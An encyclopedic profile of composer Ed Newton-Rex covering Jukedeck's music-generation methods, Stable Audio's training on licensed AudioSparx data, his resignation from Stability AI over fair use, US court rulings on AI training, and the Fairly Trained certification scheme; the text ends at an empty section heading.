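# Ed Newton-Rex: composer, founder of Jukedeck and Fairly Trained, and campaigner on AI training

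## Choral composing, and Jukedeck from 2010 to 2019

Ed Newton-Rex is a British composer of choral music who has spent most of his career on software that makes music. He founded Jukedeck, one of the first companies to offer music composed by AI, and sold it in 2019 to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. He later ran the audio team at Stability AI, which made the music generator Stable Audio. Since 2024, according to his King's College London biography, he has led Fairly Trained, a non-profit that certifies AI companies based on how they obtain the works they train on.

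Generative AI is software that learns patterns from existing examples, called training data, and produces new text, images, music or other material. Most modern music is under copyright, which gives the owner control over who may copy it. The owner, or rights holder, may be a publisher or record company rather than the person who wrote the piece. Rights holders usually charge for a licence, which is permission to use a work. The dispute over whether an AI company needs a licence before it trains on a work later made Newton-Rex a public figure.

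Jukedeck used symbolic music generation, which produces a score of notes, durations and chords for other software to turn into sound. Audio generation produces the sound directly. WaveNet, an early audio system from Google's DeepMind, learned from samples of piano music and then produced ten-second clips that Marshall (2017), in *From jingles to pop hits, AI is music to some ears*, likened to avant-garde jazz.

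### Choral music

Newton-Rex, born in 1987, joined the Choir of King's College, Cambridge, at age eight. According to Hyperion Records' *Edmund Newton-Rex*, he heard the choir's older singers perform close harmony on tour and began writing his own arrangements at the King's School, Canterbury. He returned to King's College in 2007 as a choral scholar, a student who sings in the college choir. Over the next three years he directed its close-harmony group, the King's Men, played the flute in the university jazz orchestra and wrote music for the theatre. He graduated in 2010. Screen Music Connect's *Ed Newton-Rex* lists his degree as a double-starred First in music.

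Novello and Boosey & Hawkes publish his work. Schott Music's *Ed Newton-Rex* lists six choral scores, five of them for unaccompanied choir, including one in ten parts. He has written for the King's Singers, The Thirteen and the Choir of King's College, and he composed the introit for BBC Radio 3's 2012 broadcast from the Edington Festival. The vocal ensemble VOCES8 recorded his "This Marriage" to mark the royal wedding of 2011.

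VOCES8 also premiered his best-documented piece, "I Stand In The Library", at its online festival in August 2023. The work is for choir and piano and lasts about sixteen minutes. Its words came from GPT-3, an early OpenAI text generator, and Boosey & Hawkes's edition credits the text to "GPT-3 & Ed Newton-Rex". He typed that a poem about music and solitude followed, and got a first line about standing in a library where a voice soars. He kept pressing "continue" until he had eight stanzas. In This Week Culture's *Ed Newton-Rex* (2023), he estimated that he had asked for a rewrite about ten times.

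He composed the music himself, at the piano, over a couple of months, taking ideas from the text. He added a piano to the choir because there is one in the first stanza. The odd last stanza reminded him of Christopher Smart, the poet whose lines Benjamin Britten set in *Rejoice in the Lamb*, so he borrowed the outline of Britten's piece. In his composer's note he called AI a "valuable source of inspiration". But he told This Week Culture that the experiment was a one-off, meant as "artistic exploration, rather than replacing poets", and that he found it hard to look at such systems and think they would not affect human creators. Asked whether AI could have written the music too, he said that no system of the time came close, but that one very probably would in the future.

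### From a lecture to a company

At Cambridge, Newton-Rex had wondered why nobody had made a computer write good music. He had no programming experience, but on a visit to Harvard in 2010 he sat in on an introductory computing lecture and came away thinking that coding "might not be so insurmountable after all", as he recalled in RE-WORK's *Can a computer compose good music*. In Cambridge Enterprise's *Celebrating Jukedeck's Innovation Journey* (2016), he told his first investor that he went to the library and started that day, but according to Marshall (2017), he started on the flight home. He began by entering notes as numbers and listening to what came out. He remembered being in his London bedroom when the program first produced something like a hymn.

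Accounts of Jukedeck give its starting date variously as 2010, 2012, 2014 and 2015, mostly because they confuse three events. The programming began in 2010. When the website opened in December 2015, Newton-Rex wrote, in comments gathered by Willis in *Jukedeck 2.0*, that he had started the prototype five years earlier. The company dates from 2012, according to Cambridge Enterprise's *Transforming Music with AI*. Cambridge Enterprise, the university's investment arm, provided the founding money, so its date is probably reliable. The public website came last, after what Newton-Rex described in Cambridge Judge Business School's *Jukedeck* (2019) as four years of work "largely behind closed doors". He has added to the confusion by saying that he founded Jukedeck in 2010.

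Accounts also differ on when Patrick Stobbs, his co-founder and a friend from their days as choristers, joined the company. Marshall wrote that the two founded it together in 2012. In Cambridge Enterprise's *Jukedeck working in harmony*, an executive of Cambridge Innovation Capital, another early backer, said more precisely that Stobbs left Google in 2014 to become chief operating officer. Newton-Rex calls him a co-founder, although he joined two years after the company was founded.

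### How the software composed

For the first version, Newton-Rex wrote rules setting how probable each note or chord should be in a given situation, and the program composed a piece by making weighted random choices one after another. Stobbs told Heles, in *Jukedeck remixes music composition*, that the team had broken down known theories of composition and production and "gradually taught those to our system", along with the team's own understanding of music. This approach limited the program to regularities that somebody had thought to write down.

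Newton-Rex therefore hired programmers to rebuild the system around neural networks, which learn the probabilities from examples. In Inverse's *Personal A.I. Composer Jukedeck Tests If Music Still Needs Humans*, he said the team trained a network to take in short sequences of notes and chords and predict what should come next. The changeover was gradual. The company's entry for an advertising prize, Cannes Lions' *Jukedeck* (2016), describes a system that combined the rules of music theory with machine learning. There is no right answer in music to check a network's output against, so the staff, nearly all of them musicians, listened to the results and tracked whether people downloaded more tracks after a change.

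Either way, the composing software produced only a score. A separate program then chose and mixed the sounds, and the customer received an MP3 file within about fifteen seconds of the request. Newton-Rex is also one of the inventors of this production stage, the subject of a US patent application titled *Modular Automated Music Production Server* (Chanquion, Cooper and colleagues, 2020). In *Jukedeck wants to be your band for video soundtracks* (2015), a reviewer for The Next Web liked the electronic, ambient and folk tracks but advised readers to avoid the electric guitars and rock drums, which sounded synthetic. By late 2016 the team was also working on audio generation, and Newton-Rex played an early sample at a conference in Helsinki.

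Newton-Rex now campaigns on AI training, so it matters what Jukedeck's networks were trained on, but there is little public information about it. "You feed in loads of music," he told the BBC in an interview quoted in Limelight's *Jukedeck uses artificial intelligence to create royalty free music*, without specifying whose. The only specific account is a single sentence in Mother Jones' *Artificial Intelligence Transform The Way We Make Music* (2019), which says he fed in thousands of melodies that his own team had composed, in pop, blues, folk and other genres. That is plausible for a company full of composers. If those melodies were the only training data, Jukedeck had little need of outside licences, since a British employer normally owns the copyright in what its staff write for it. No source says whether the commercial system was also trained on other people's music, or with what permission.

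### StructureNet

A network that predicts each note from the notes before it tends to produce tunes that lack the repetition human composers use, such as a rhythm that returns two bars later or a phrase that reappears a step higher. *StructureNet* (Medeot, Cherla and colleagues, 2018) proposed a way to add this repetition. Newton-Rex was one of the paper's eight authors, seven of whom worked at Jukedeck.

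Their method pairs a melody network, which predicts notes, with a structure network, which predicts repeats. To find examples of repetition for training the structure network, they ran a search program over a collection of tunes. The program wrote out each tune as a string of durations and a string of intervals (the steps between neighbouring notes) and looked for stretches that recurred. It then labelled every semiquaver (sixteenth note) as part of a repeated rhythm, part of a repeat of both rhythm and melody (at the original pitch or shifted up or down), or "free music". For repeats, the labels also recorded how far back the original was, from half a crotchet to sixteen crotchets (quarter notes). The structure network learned from these sequences of labels when repeats tend to occur and of what kind.

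When the system composes, the melody network gives every possible next note a probability, P. The structure network gives every possible repeat a probability, Q. Some notes would carry a given repeat forward and others would break it off, and the system uses that to reweight the notes:

W(note) = P(note) × the sum, over all repeats the note fits, of Q(repeat) / μ(repeat)

Here μ(repeat) is the total probability the melody network assigned to the notes that fit that repeat. Every note fits free music, so its μ is 1.

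Suppose the melody network assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to notes A, B and C. The structure network assigns 0.6 to a repeat that only B would continue, and 0.4 to free music.

| Note | P | From the repeat | From free music | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 × 0.4 / 1 = 0.20 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 × 0.6 / 0.3 = 0.60 | 0.3 × 0.4 / 1 = 0.12 | 0.72 |
| C | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 × 0.4 / 1 = 0.08 | 0.08 |

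B was initially the second most likely note and is now clearly the most likely. If the weights do not already add up to 1, the system rescales them so that they do. It then draws a note at random according to the new probabilities, picks one of the repeats that the note fits, and passes that repeat back to the structure network before the next round.

Medeot and colleagues say this encourages repeats without forcing them, because the melody network can "override" the suggestion if it gives the notes for a repeat a very low probability. The formula leaves less room for that than they imply. If B's probability in the example drops from 0.3 to 0.003, its weight is still just over 0.6, because μ shrinks along with P. Instead, the share that the structure network gives to free music keeps repetition in check.

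They took 450 folk tunes in 4/4 time from the Nottingham dataset, a public collection that Jukedeck's researchers had cleaned up. They cut each tune to sixteen bars, moved it into C major, and used 360 for training and 90 for validation. Then they generated melodies with and without the structure network and compared both sets with the real tunes using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of frequencies departs from another and is zero when the two match. Adding the structure network reduced the divergence from 0.0483 to 0.0083 for the number of repeats at each distance, and from 0.0996 to 0.025 for the lengths of the repeats. The mix of pitches stayed about as close to that of the real tunes as before.

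The result is good for so little data, but narrow. The measures count what the structure network had learned to imitate, and the tunes were short, with a single melodic line. The researchers posted samples and left readers to judge whether the tunes were more enjoyable. No source shows that Jukedeck's public website ever used the method, but the company thought it worth patenting. The same eight people are the inventors on *Method of generating music data* (Medeot, Cherla and colleagues, 2024), a US patent that dates from a February 2019 filing and now belongs to ByteDance.

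### Customers, prices and musicians' jobs

Private investors at first told Newton-Rex that it was too early to back him. Jukedeck raised seed money from Cambridge Enterprise in 2012, £500,000 in 2014, and £2 million in December 2015 in a round led by Cambridge Innovation Capital. That month he won the start-up contest at TechCrunch Disrupt in London with a partly rapped pitch. Jukedeck's staff grew from 13 to about 20 by 2017.

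Jukedeck aimed first at people who make YouTube videos and need background music that won't bring a copyright claim. At the launch, individuals and businesses with fewer than ten employees could download five tracks a month free. Each further track cost $6.99 (LaJeunesse, 2015, *Jukedeck Creates Custom Soundtracks in Minutes*). Larger companies paid $21.99 for a licence. Jukedeck kept the copyright in everything its software generated, unless the customer bought the copyright for $199.

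Visitors to Jukedeck had made more than half a million tracks by early 2017, about a million by that September, and eventually more than a million. Stobbs would not tell Marshall how many tracks the company had sold, saying only that Coca-Cola's British division had a monthly subscription. In The Next Web's *How 'creative AI' can change the future of music for everyone* (2017), Newton-Rex admitted that the company had not really been making money from YouTubers, whom it had courted to prove that the music was good enough to use.

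In 2016, Newton-Rex denied in Quartz's *This is what music written by AI sounds like* that Jukedeck threatened composers' livelihoods, and pointed out that producers were asking to use its files in their own pieces. This was a weak answer, because in the same interview he promoted Jukedeck as an improvement on the stock libraries where video makers got their music. Composers earn money from those libraries, so Jukedeck could replace some of their work.

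By February 2017 he had changed his position. He told The Next Web that it would be "misleading to say that AI won't take any jobs", and that he expected every industry to lose some. He still argued for going ahead, because musical training is long and expensive, which in his view made composition "kind of the reserve of the elites". AI would "democratize" it by letting far more people make music, and make it to suit themselves. He compared the fears about AI with the old campaign against synthesizers, instruments that eventually gave rise to new genres.

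Three composers with experience in stock music replied in the same article. Dmitry Lifshitz, a best-selling composer on the AudioJungle marketplace, thought that Jukedeck was still years behind a human, and that its music was fine for a video blogger but useless to an advertising agency. But he agreed that stock composers would probably need another income once the software improved, and he was already building his own AI tool. Olexandr Ignatov compared the tracks to fast food and doubted that a machine could ever write a film score that gives people goosebumps, because only a living creature has something to communicate. Vladimir Ponikarovsky, who had moved from stock music into games, thought the software was a useful aid for composers, but that people who knew no better could use it to flood the market with poor work.

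Newton-Rex partly agreed with Ignatov. He told RE-WORK that AI learned from music alone, whereas composers also draw on relationships, emotions and memories, so its music could not match theirs emotionally "for now". None of the four disputed Lifshitz's point about the cheap end of the market, where customers want something inoffensive behind a video and choose by price. Democratising music does not help the people who lose that income, and Newton-Rex offered no remedy for them in 2017. He has since become far more worried about AI replacing musicians.

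### The sale to ByteDance

In July 2019 reporters noticed that Jukedeck's website had gone offline and that its staff had changed employers on LinkedIn. At least five of them, including Newton-Rex, had moved to ByteDance, some as early as April. *China's ByteDance ventures into AI-generated music with Jukedeck deal* (Goh, 2019) cited a person with knowledge of the deal, who said ByteDance had bought some of Jukedeck's intellectual property and hired several of its people. The South China Morning Post's *ByteDance spurs TikTok's global expansion by snapping up music tech* reported that ByteDance had bought the company itself for an undisclosed sum, and Newton-Rex also calls the deal an acquisition. ByteDance declined to comment.

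Jukedeck probably appealed to ByteDance because its software made music that nobody else owned. TikTok's videos depended on songs that belonged to the big record companies, which were demanding more money for them. ByteDance also got people who understood both halves of Jukedeck's system. Gabriele Medeot and Katerina Kosta had worked on StructureNet, and Pierre Chanquion and David Trevelyan had worked on the production software. Newton-Rex became director of ByteDance's AI lab in London.

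## Product jobs, Stability AI and the resignation, 2019 to 2023

At ByteDance, Newton-Rex was product director of the AI lab, where TikTok hoped to build on Jukedeck's technology. He then became product lead for TikTok in Europe. He also helped found the AI Song Contest, a competition for songs written with the help of AI.

He next became chief product officer of Voisey, a music app bought by Snap, the parent company of Snapchat. Published accounts conflict on the dates of his move and the sale. Music Business Worldwide, a trade publication, introduced a podcast interview by saying that he left TikTok in 2021 for Voisey, which was "subsequently sold" to Snap. But its preface to his resignation letter, *Why I just resigned from my job in generative AI*, dates the sale to late 2020. If the sale date is right, he joined Voisey either before 2021 or after Snap had bought it. An independent company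 seems more likely to have a chief product officer, which would favour the earlier date, but that is a guess.

He joined Stability AI in November 2022 and became vice-president of audio the following February, according to Silicon Republic. The London company was known for Stable Diffusion, which makes images from written descriptions, and had just raised $101 million at a valuation of $1 billion. He was then telling the music business that it stood to gain from AI. In a spring 2023 interview quoted in Music Business Worldwide's *Stability AI launches text-to-music generator trained on licensed content*, he said the main benefit would be "increasing value for rights holders", because AI could lengthen a track to fit an advertisement, change its instruments to suit a video or make it respond to a runner's pace.

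### How Stable Audio works

Stability AI released Stable Audio, a music and sound generator, on 13 September 2023. Users type a description, such as a genre, instruments, mood and tempo, and choose a length. According to Stability AI's *Announcing Stable Audio, a product for music & sound generation*, paying subscribers could generate 90-second tracks for use in commercial projects.

Unlike Jukedeck, Stable Audio generates audio without producing a score at any stage. *Fast Timing-Conditioned Latent Audio Diffusion* (Evans, Carr and colleagues, 2024) describes the method, which begins with compression. A 95-second stereo recording at CD quality contains about 8.4 million numbers, too many to process quickly. One network compresses them to about 262,000, or 1/32 of the original amount, and can expand them again into nearly the same sound. The system works with this compressed version, called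 a latent, until the last step.

The generating itself is done by diffusion, in which a network learns to remove noise. During training, the system takes a compressed recording, z, and mixes it with random noise, ε:

mixture = cos(πt/2) × z + sin(πt/2) × ε

The mixture ranges from all recording when t is 0 to all noise when t is 1. A network with 907 million adjustable values learns to separate the recording from the noise in mixtures from across this range.

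The model is guided by a description of the recording, which a text encoder turns into numbers. The encoder learned from the recordings and their catalogue entries to give descriptions similar numbers to the sounds they match. Evans and colleagues made the training prompts from randomly chosen catalogue details, so that a user can mention the tempo, for example, and leave out the mood.

The network also receives the excerpt's start time and the full length of the original file, both in seconds. For an excerpt that starts 14 seconds into a three-minute track, the numbers are 14 and 180. Earlier audio diffusion models were trained on random excerpts without this information, and their music tended to start or stop in the middle of a phrase. These numbers let the network learn how tracks begin and end.

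To make a 30-second track, the system starts with pure noise and gives the network the user's prompt and the numbers 0 and 30. The network removes the noise over 100 steps. At each step it makes one estimate with these instructions and one without them, and the system exaggerates the difference, roughly as follows:

estimate = without + 6 × (with − without)

The first network then expands the result into 30 seconds of music and 65 seconds of silence, which the software can trim off.

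Evans and colleagues report that generating 95 seconds of audio took eight seconds on one Nvidia A100 chip, whereas Stability's launch publicity had promised less than one second. They also found that the music could have an introduction, a development and an ending. Jukedeck's researchers had needed a second network to approach this structure even in sixteen-bar tunes.

### What Stability licensed, and what it did not

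The training data came from AudioSparx, a stock music library, and consisted of 806,284 files totaling 19,500 hours. About two-thirds of the files were music, a quarter were sound effects, and the rest were recordings of single instruments. In exchange, Stability agreed to share revenue from the product, including with the artists whose work was used. Artists could opt out, and about 10% did, according to DailyAI's *Stable Audio produces hi-fidelity AI-generated music*. No source gives the percentage of revenue shared or the amount any artist received.

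Artists were included unless they opted out. Newton-Rex later campaigned against writing opt-out into law, and a critic could fairly point to this arrangement. However, AudioSparx already represented these artists and had negotiated payment before the training began.

Stable Diffusion, by contrast, was trained on images from across the web. In an analysis of 12 million of them, cited by Silicon Republic, about 47% came from 100 sites, and Pinterest was the largest source. Getty Images, which sells stock photographs, sued Stability in January 2023 for allegedly copying millions of its pictures.

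Stability AI was therefore licensing music for training while defending its unlicensed use of images. Stable Audio showed that a developer could release a competitive music generator using only licensed data. It is weaker evidence about other kinds of AI, because one contract with one library, AudioSparx, covered the whole training set. Developers who train language models on billions of texts have no equivalent single source to license from.

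### The resignation

In 2023 the US Copyright Office asked for public comments on generative AI. Stability argued in a 23-page submission that AI development is an "acceptable, transformative, and socially-beneficial use of existing content" protected by fair use. Newton-Rex had been unable to change the company's position. On 15 November he announced on X that he had resigned, and Music Business Worldwide published his letter.

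In the letter, Newton-Rex thanked Emad Mostaque, Stability's chief executive, for the chance to build Stable Audio. He called the company's view more nuanced than some competitors', and noted that most of the large AI companies took the same position on fair use. He told Smith (2023), in *Stability AI's outgoing head of audio reckons GenAI is broken*, that he saw no "malice" in these companies and that they believed they were building tools that would help people. "I'm a supporter of generative AI," he wrote, after 13 years of working on it, but he did not support training models on creators' work without permission when those models might replace them. He hoped that others inside the companies would speak up too.

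Stability thanked him for his contribution and wished him well. Mostaque responded to the post by sharing the submission that Newton-Rex had resigned over.

### His two arguments

Fair use lets people copy some copyrighted material without permission. US law has no fixed formula for it. Judges weigh four factors together, case by case:

1. The purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial. Judges ask whether the use is "transformative", meaning that it adds something new, with a further purpose, and does not merely replace the original.
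2. The nature of the copied work. Creative works generally get more protection than factual ones.
3. How much of the work the user copied, and how important that part was.
4. The effect on the market for the copied work, or on its value. This is market harm.

Newton-Rex relied on the fourth fair use factor, the effect on the market for the original work. He wrote in his letter that people can clearly use generative models to make works that compete with the ones the models were trained on, so he did not see how training them could be fair use.

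This argument leaves out two qualifications. Market harm is only one factor in fair use, although the Supreme Court once described it as "undoubtedly the single most important", and more recently the Court has stressed the first factor as well. Copyright law also does not count every lost sale as harm. A harsh review can ruin a book's sales without infringing anything. The harm that counts usually comes from a substitute for the copied work, and a new song in the same style may not qualify, even if an advertiser uses it instead of the old one.

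His other argument was that the practice was wrong whatever the statute said, and he pointed out that nobody had designed fair use with generative AI in mind. He thought it wrong because society has arranged for creators to live off copyright, and companies worth billions were using their work without asking to build products that could compete with it. He told Smith that future laws should require consent at a minimum and leave the rest to negotiation, since developers could pay up front, share revenue or give creators a stake in the company.

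A court ruling in favour of AI companies would not refute Newton-Rex's argument. A harder problem for it is whose consent counts, because copyright gives the decision to the rights holder. A record company may agree to training that the composer objects to. Newton-Rex wrote about creators, but a licensing rule protects them only to the extent that their contracts do.

### Is training transformative?

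Mostaque had told Sifted in January 2023 that Stable Diffusion's images were "transformative", which is an argument about a model's output. Lawyers for AI companies now rely more on an argument about training itself. The U.S. Department of Justice makes that argument at length in its *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026), which it filed on 1 September 2026 in the New York litigation in which The New York Times, book authors and publishers are suing OpenAI.

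A newspaper article exists to inform or entertain a reader, but according to the department, a developer copies it to teach a model the statistical patterns of language, and nobody reads the training copy. The brief relies on *Google v. Oracle*, in which the Supreme Court allowed Google to copy existing computer code because it used the code to build a new platform. It also relies on *Authors Guild v. Google*, in which an appeals court approved scanning whole books for a search engine that showed only snippets.

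Rights holders reject this. Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents them as an outside party in the same litigation, argues that training has no transformative purpose, and that even a transformative purpose would not settle the case. It relies on the Supreme Court's 2023 decision in *Warhol v. Goldsmith*, which requires judges to look at the specific use someone makes of a work. This is the important point for Newton-Rex's argument, because if a company copies songs to sell music to the people who buy songs, its purpose starts to look like that of the originals, however complex the mathematics involved.

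### What US judges have said about market harm

Two federal judges in California ruled on AI training within days of each other in June 2025, both in cases brought by authors. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup called the training "transformative—spectacularly so" and saw no relevant harm, because it had not given the public copies or "infringing knockoffs" of the books. He ruled separately against Anthropic over the pirated books it had stored in a central library. That led to one of the largest settlements in US copyright history, according to *Training on Trial* (2026).

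In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria agreed that training was highly transformative but came close to Newton-Rex's view of the fourth factor. He wrote that a model trained on books could "flood the market with competing works" and so weaken the incentive to write, even if none of its output resembled any particular book. He called this market dilution and thought developers would generally need to pay. Meta still won because the plaintiffs had barely argued the point, so his remarks on dilution are not binding. He also acknowledged that the theory had never decided a case before. In a May 2025 report, the Copyright Office appeared to support a similar theory, while finding that some training would be fair use and some would not.

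The Department of Justice wants courts to drop the idea. It argues that Chhabria treated two separate uses as one. Training copies whole works without showing them to anyone, while outputs reach the public but seldom resemble a protected work closely enough to infringe. An output that doesn't resemble the original can't substitute for it in the legal sense, because nobody owns a genre. The department cites Joan Didion, who typed out Hemingway's stories as a teenager to learn how his sentences worked. It says that, by Chhabria's reasoning, she would have owed Hemingway for everything she later published.

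The example works well against the idea that learning from a work creates a permanent debt. It is weaker against dilution, which is about quantity, because Didion was one writer and could not produce a million books a week. The brief also doesn't separate training from outputs consistently. The department treats outputs as irrelevant to training when it counts harm, but its public benefits include the stories, songs and film scripts that people will make with the trained models. It is hard to see why the balance should include the benefits of outputs but not the harm they do.

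Judge Sidney Stein, who is hearing the OpenAI cases, does not have to follow the Justice Department's brief. The brief is partly a statement of policy, in which the department warns that licence fees would shut out smaller developers, subsidise "old mainstream media companies" and help foreign rivals. Techdirt's *The DOJ's AI Fair Use Brief Is Correct* endorsed the argument but said that this Justice Department had no credibility.

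Four weeks later, the first appeals court to rule on AI training sided with the rights holder. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal database whose editors write headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in each judgment. Ross Intelligence used thousands of them to train a rival search engine. In February 2025 a trial judge rejected its fair use defence. He found for Thomson Reuters on the purpose of the use and market harm, and for Ross on the two less important factors (Jenner & Block, *Court Decides That Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training*). The Third Circuit upheld the ruling on 29 September 2026, holding that 2,243 headnotes were protected and that Ross had no right to train a competitor on them (Brinsa, 2026, *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*). The judges considered it an "ordinary copyright case", Law360 reported in *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'*.

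The Ross decision is hard to reconcile with the Justice Department's theory. Ross's search engine answered questions with court opinions, which anyone may copy, and did not show users the headnotes. Ross still lost because of what it had built with the headnotes. But the decision gives Newton-Rex only limited support, because Ross's system was not generative and was meant to replace one particular product, owned by the plaintiff. A chatbot trained on millions of books is not meant to replace any one of them in that way, though a music generator trained without permission on a stock library and sold to that library's customers probably would be. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), written from the perspective of authors who favour broad fair use, called the ruling a disservice to the doctrine.

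Sag (2025), in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, noted that the trial judge in Ross had also counted harm to the market for AI training data. Copyright Alliance now makes the same argument against OpenAI, pointing to "robust licensing markets" for training. Stable Audio's deal with AudioSparx is an example of such a market. This reasoning can be circular. A developer owes a licence fee only if training is not fair use, so the missing fee cannot by itself prove that it isn't.

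### The case against wider copyright

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US civil liberties group, opposes Newton-Rex's position for reasons that have little to do with AI companies' profits. In August 2026 it filed a joint brief with Chamber of Progress, a technology industry coalition some of whose partners sell generative AI, in a California case about training. The *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation and Chamber of Progress* (2026) argues that copyright exists to stop infringement, not "creative competition". According to the brief, courts would be protecting existing owners from newcomers if a general-purpose tool became unlawful because someone might use it to make rival works, and only Congress should make a change that large.

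The two groups compare AI with the camera. Portrait painters feared the camera would replace them, but it led to a revival of portrait painting and gave artists reproductions to sell. *EFF to Courts* (2026), by Noble and McSherry, adds the composer John Philip Sousa, who predicted in 1906 that the player piano and the gramophone would destroy composition. These examples are fair reasons to be wary of such predictions, and Newton-Rex once defended Jukedeck with the story of the synthesizer. But they don't bear on his complaint about consent, because nobody needed to copy the portrait painters' work to build a camera.

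EFF's better point, argued by Noble and McSherry, is that stronger copyright would lock in "existing gatekeepers" and help neither the public nor individual artists. In *Rewriting Copyright Law for Generative AI Would Hurt Everyone* (2026), they add that a narrower fair use doctrine would also affect researchers, journalists and people with disabilities, none of whom are parties to these cases. Newton-Rex's consent rule would give creators bargaining power, but it may not help a composer who has signed away the copyright.

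Outsiders had filed more than 50 briefs in the OpenAI litigation by early November 2026, according to *WTF now?! #59* (Bledsoe, 2026). Music publishers have brought a case closer to Newton-Rex's field, suing Anthropic in California over song lyrics. On 21 October the judge suggested that AI-written "mash-up" lyrics might be fair use, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. Nine days later she called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about which kinds of output were in dispute.

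## Fairly Trained and its certification, from 2024

Newton-Rex left Stability AI without a plan. In Scientific American's *This Computer Scientist Seeks a Future Where AI Development Values Copyright*, he recalled that he kept telling journalists some companies licensed their training data, and they kept asking which ones. A certificate seemed the quickest way to answer, so in January 2024, two months after resigning, he launched the non-profit Fairly Trained.

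Buyers had no easy way to find out which AI developers had consent to use their training data. One company might even buy licences for its audio model but not for its language model, much as Stability had licensed music but not images. Fairly Trained said in its launch announcement that many consumers and companies would prefer developers who had consent, but it gave no figures for that demand.

Newton-Rex also told Scientific American that AI developers need data, chips and skilled staff, and that companies spending millions on chips and staff have no good reason to expect data for free. A developer could reply that it pays for chips because the law requires it to, and that the fair use cases will decide whether it must also pay for data.

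### What a company must show

The Licensed Model certification is open to generative models of every kind. Fairly Trained's *Licensed Model Certification* requires all of a model's training data to fit at least one of four descriptions:

1. A party with the necessary rights supplied it under a contract, explicitly for use as training data.
2. It carries an open licence, which lets anyone reuse a work on stated terms, and those terms suit the use.
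3. It is in the public domain throughout the world.
4. The developer owns it outright.

The third condition is stricter than it looks, because copyright lasts for different periods in different countries. A novel published in 1928 is in the public domain in the United States, but if its author died in 1970, it is still under copyright in Britain.

Fairly Trained refuses to certify any developer that relies on fair use or a similar exception, which it treats as a sign that rights holders have not agreed. A company could therefore win its fair use case in court and still be ineligible.

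The data rules also apply to any outside model the applicant builds into its system and any model that generates synthetic data (AI output used as training data). The applicant must have a "robust process" for checking that its suppliers hold the rights they are selling, and another for recording which data went into each model.

A company applies through a short online form, then sends a written submission describing its training data and how it ensures that employees use nothing else. Fairly Trained itself reviews the submission and may ask for more information. It reassesses each certified company every year. Fees depend on revenue. A company earning under $100,000 pays $150 to apply and $500 a year, while one earning more than $10 million pays $500 to apply and $6,000 a year.

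### Members and backers

Nine companies held the certificate at launch. Bria, an Israeli company, makes images, and the other eight work in music and sound: Beatoven.ai, Boomy, Endel, LifeScore, Rightsify, Somms.ai, Soundful and Tuney. Newton-Rex said he had gone to small companies first because they move faster, and that many of the largest could not have qualified anyway.

Fairly Trained's first supporters were mostly rights holders and their trade bodies: Universal Music Group, the music company Concord, the sound library Pro Sound Effects, the Association of American Publishers and the Association of Independent Music Publishers. The Authors Guild and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA joined in March 2024. Fairly Trained has four advisers: composer Max Richter, media lawyer Elizabeth Moody, Association of American Publishers president Maria Pallante and Siri co-founder Tom Gruber. Gruber also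 co-founded LifeScore, one of the first nine companies that Fairly Trained certified. The certification rules do not address conflicts of interest.

Fairly Trained issued five more certifications that March, according to its *Announcing our newly certified models (including LLM & speech) and new supporters*. They went to the music companies Infinite Album and Lemonaide, the virtual metal band Frostbite Orckings, the voice company Voicemod, and KL3M, a language model from 273 Ventures.

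In July 2024, Fairly Trained's *Updating our individual model certification* introduced a separate badge for single models. An image generator often combines several models, as Stable Audio does, and the company selling the generator may not have trained them all. Holders of the badge must tell users which parts of the system are certified and which are not. The music generator Jen and the voice tool Kits AI were the first to receive the badge.

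By December 2025, Fairly Trained's published list had 13 names. Eleven were in music, and the others were Voicemod and KL3M, still the only language model. The list included no large AI developers or image generators. Bria, Jen and Kits AI were no longer on it, and Fairly Trained gave no reason. They may have failed a reassessment or stopped paying.

The scheme appears to have stopped growing. There is no public sign of a new certificate since those for Jen and Kits AI, and Music Business Worldwide, which covered the 2024 announcements, had reported none by March 2026. At launch, Fairly Trained planned further certifications to address questions such as opt-in and opt-out, but in August 2026 its home page still described the original one.

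### How much the label can prove

Fairly Trained does not inspect a company's systems. "A lot of this is trust-based right now," Newton-Rex told Scientific American in early 2024. He thought trust was adequate for the time being because companies that train without licences were "pretty open about it".

That was a reasonable way to begin, since a developer arguing in court that training is fair use can hardly apply for a certificate that forbids it. But the method cannot detect a company that lies or has been careless about a supplier. Fairly Trained expects certified companies to report any change in their practices and can withdraw a certificate if new information emerges, so it depends on the company or an outsider to come forward. The fees would not pay for much more checking. Dan Holloway, a reporter for an association of self-published authors, compared the scheme to the Forest Stewardship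 Council's label for timber, but that label involves auditors visiting the forests.

Bria's disclosures show how much a short label can leave out. European Union law requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. In its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), Bria reports that it trained its FIBO image models on 479 million licensed images and scraped nothing. It also volunteers that the models include a part made by Alibaba that compresses images and a part made by Hugging Face that processes prompts. The Hugging Face part was trained on 11.2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web pages, code and other text. Bria makes "no representation" about where the training data for either part came from.

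Under Fairly Trained's rule on outside models, a system like this could pass as a whole only if both parts met the same four conditions. The badge for single models seems designed for such cases, but Bria also used other companies' AI models to caption its training images. The EU's disclosure form does not count such captions as synthetic data. Fairly Trained's rules don't define synthetic data, though the captions are plainly AI output that Bria's model was trained on. If they do count, the models that wrote them must also meet the four conditions. Those models would not need their own certificates, but Bria would have to know what they were trained on, and few developers publish that. None of this explains why Bria is missing from the list, since it earned its certificate in 2024 with earlier models.

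A larger weakness is that a licence from a record label or a stock image library is enough for certification, even if the musician or photographer was never asked. Fairly Trained acknowledges that creators disagree about this and says it does not propose the certificate as "an end to the debate over what creator consent should look like". It argues that licensing is still worth recognising when the alternative is scraping, and that rights holders can bargain for payment and credit once developers have to ask permission.

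This is a fair defence of the rule but not of the advertising. On its home page, Fairly Trained tells buyers that the scheme shows which companies think "creator consent" is important, but the rules require the consent of whoever controls the rights.

### Can developers do without unlicensed work?

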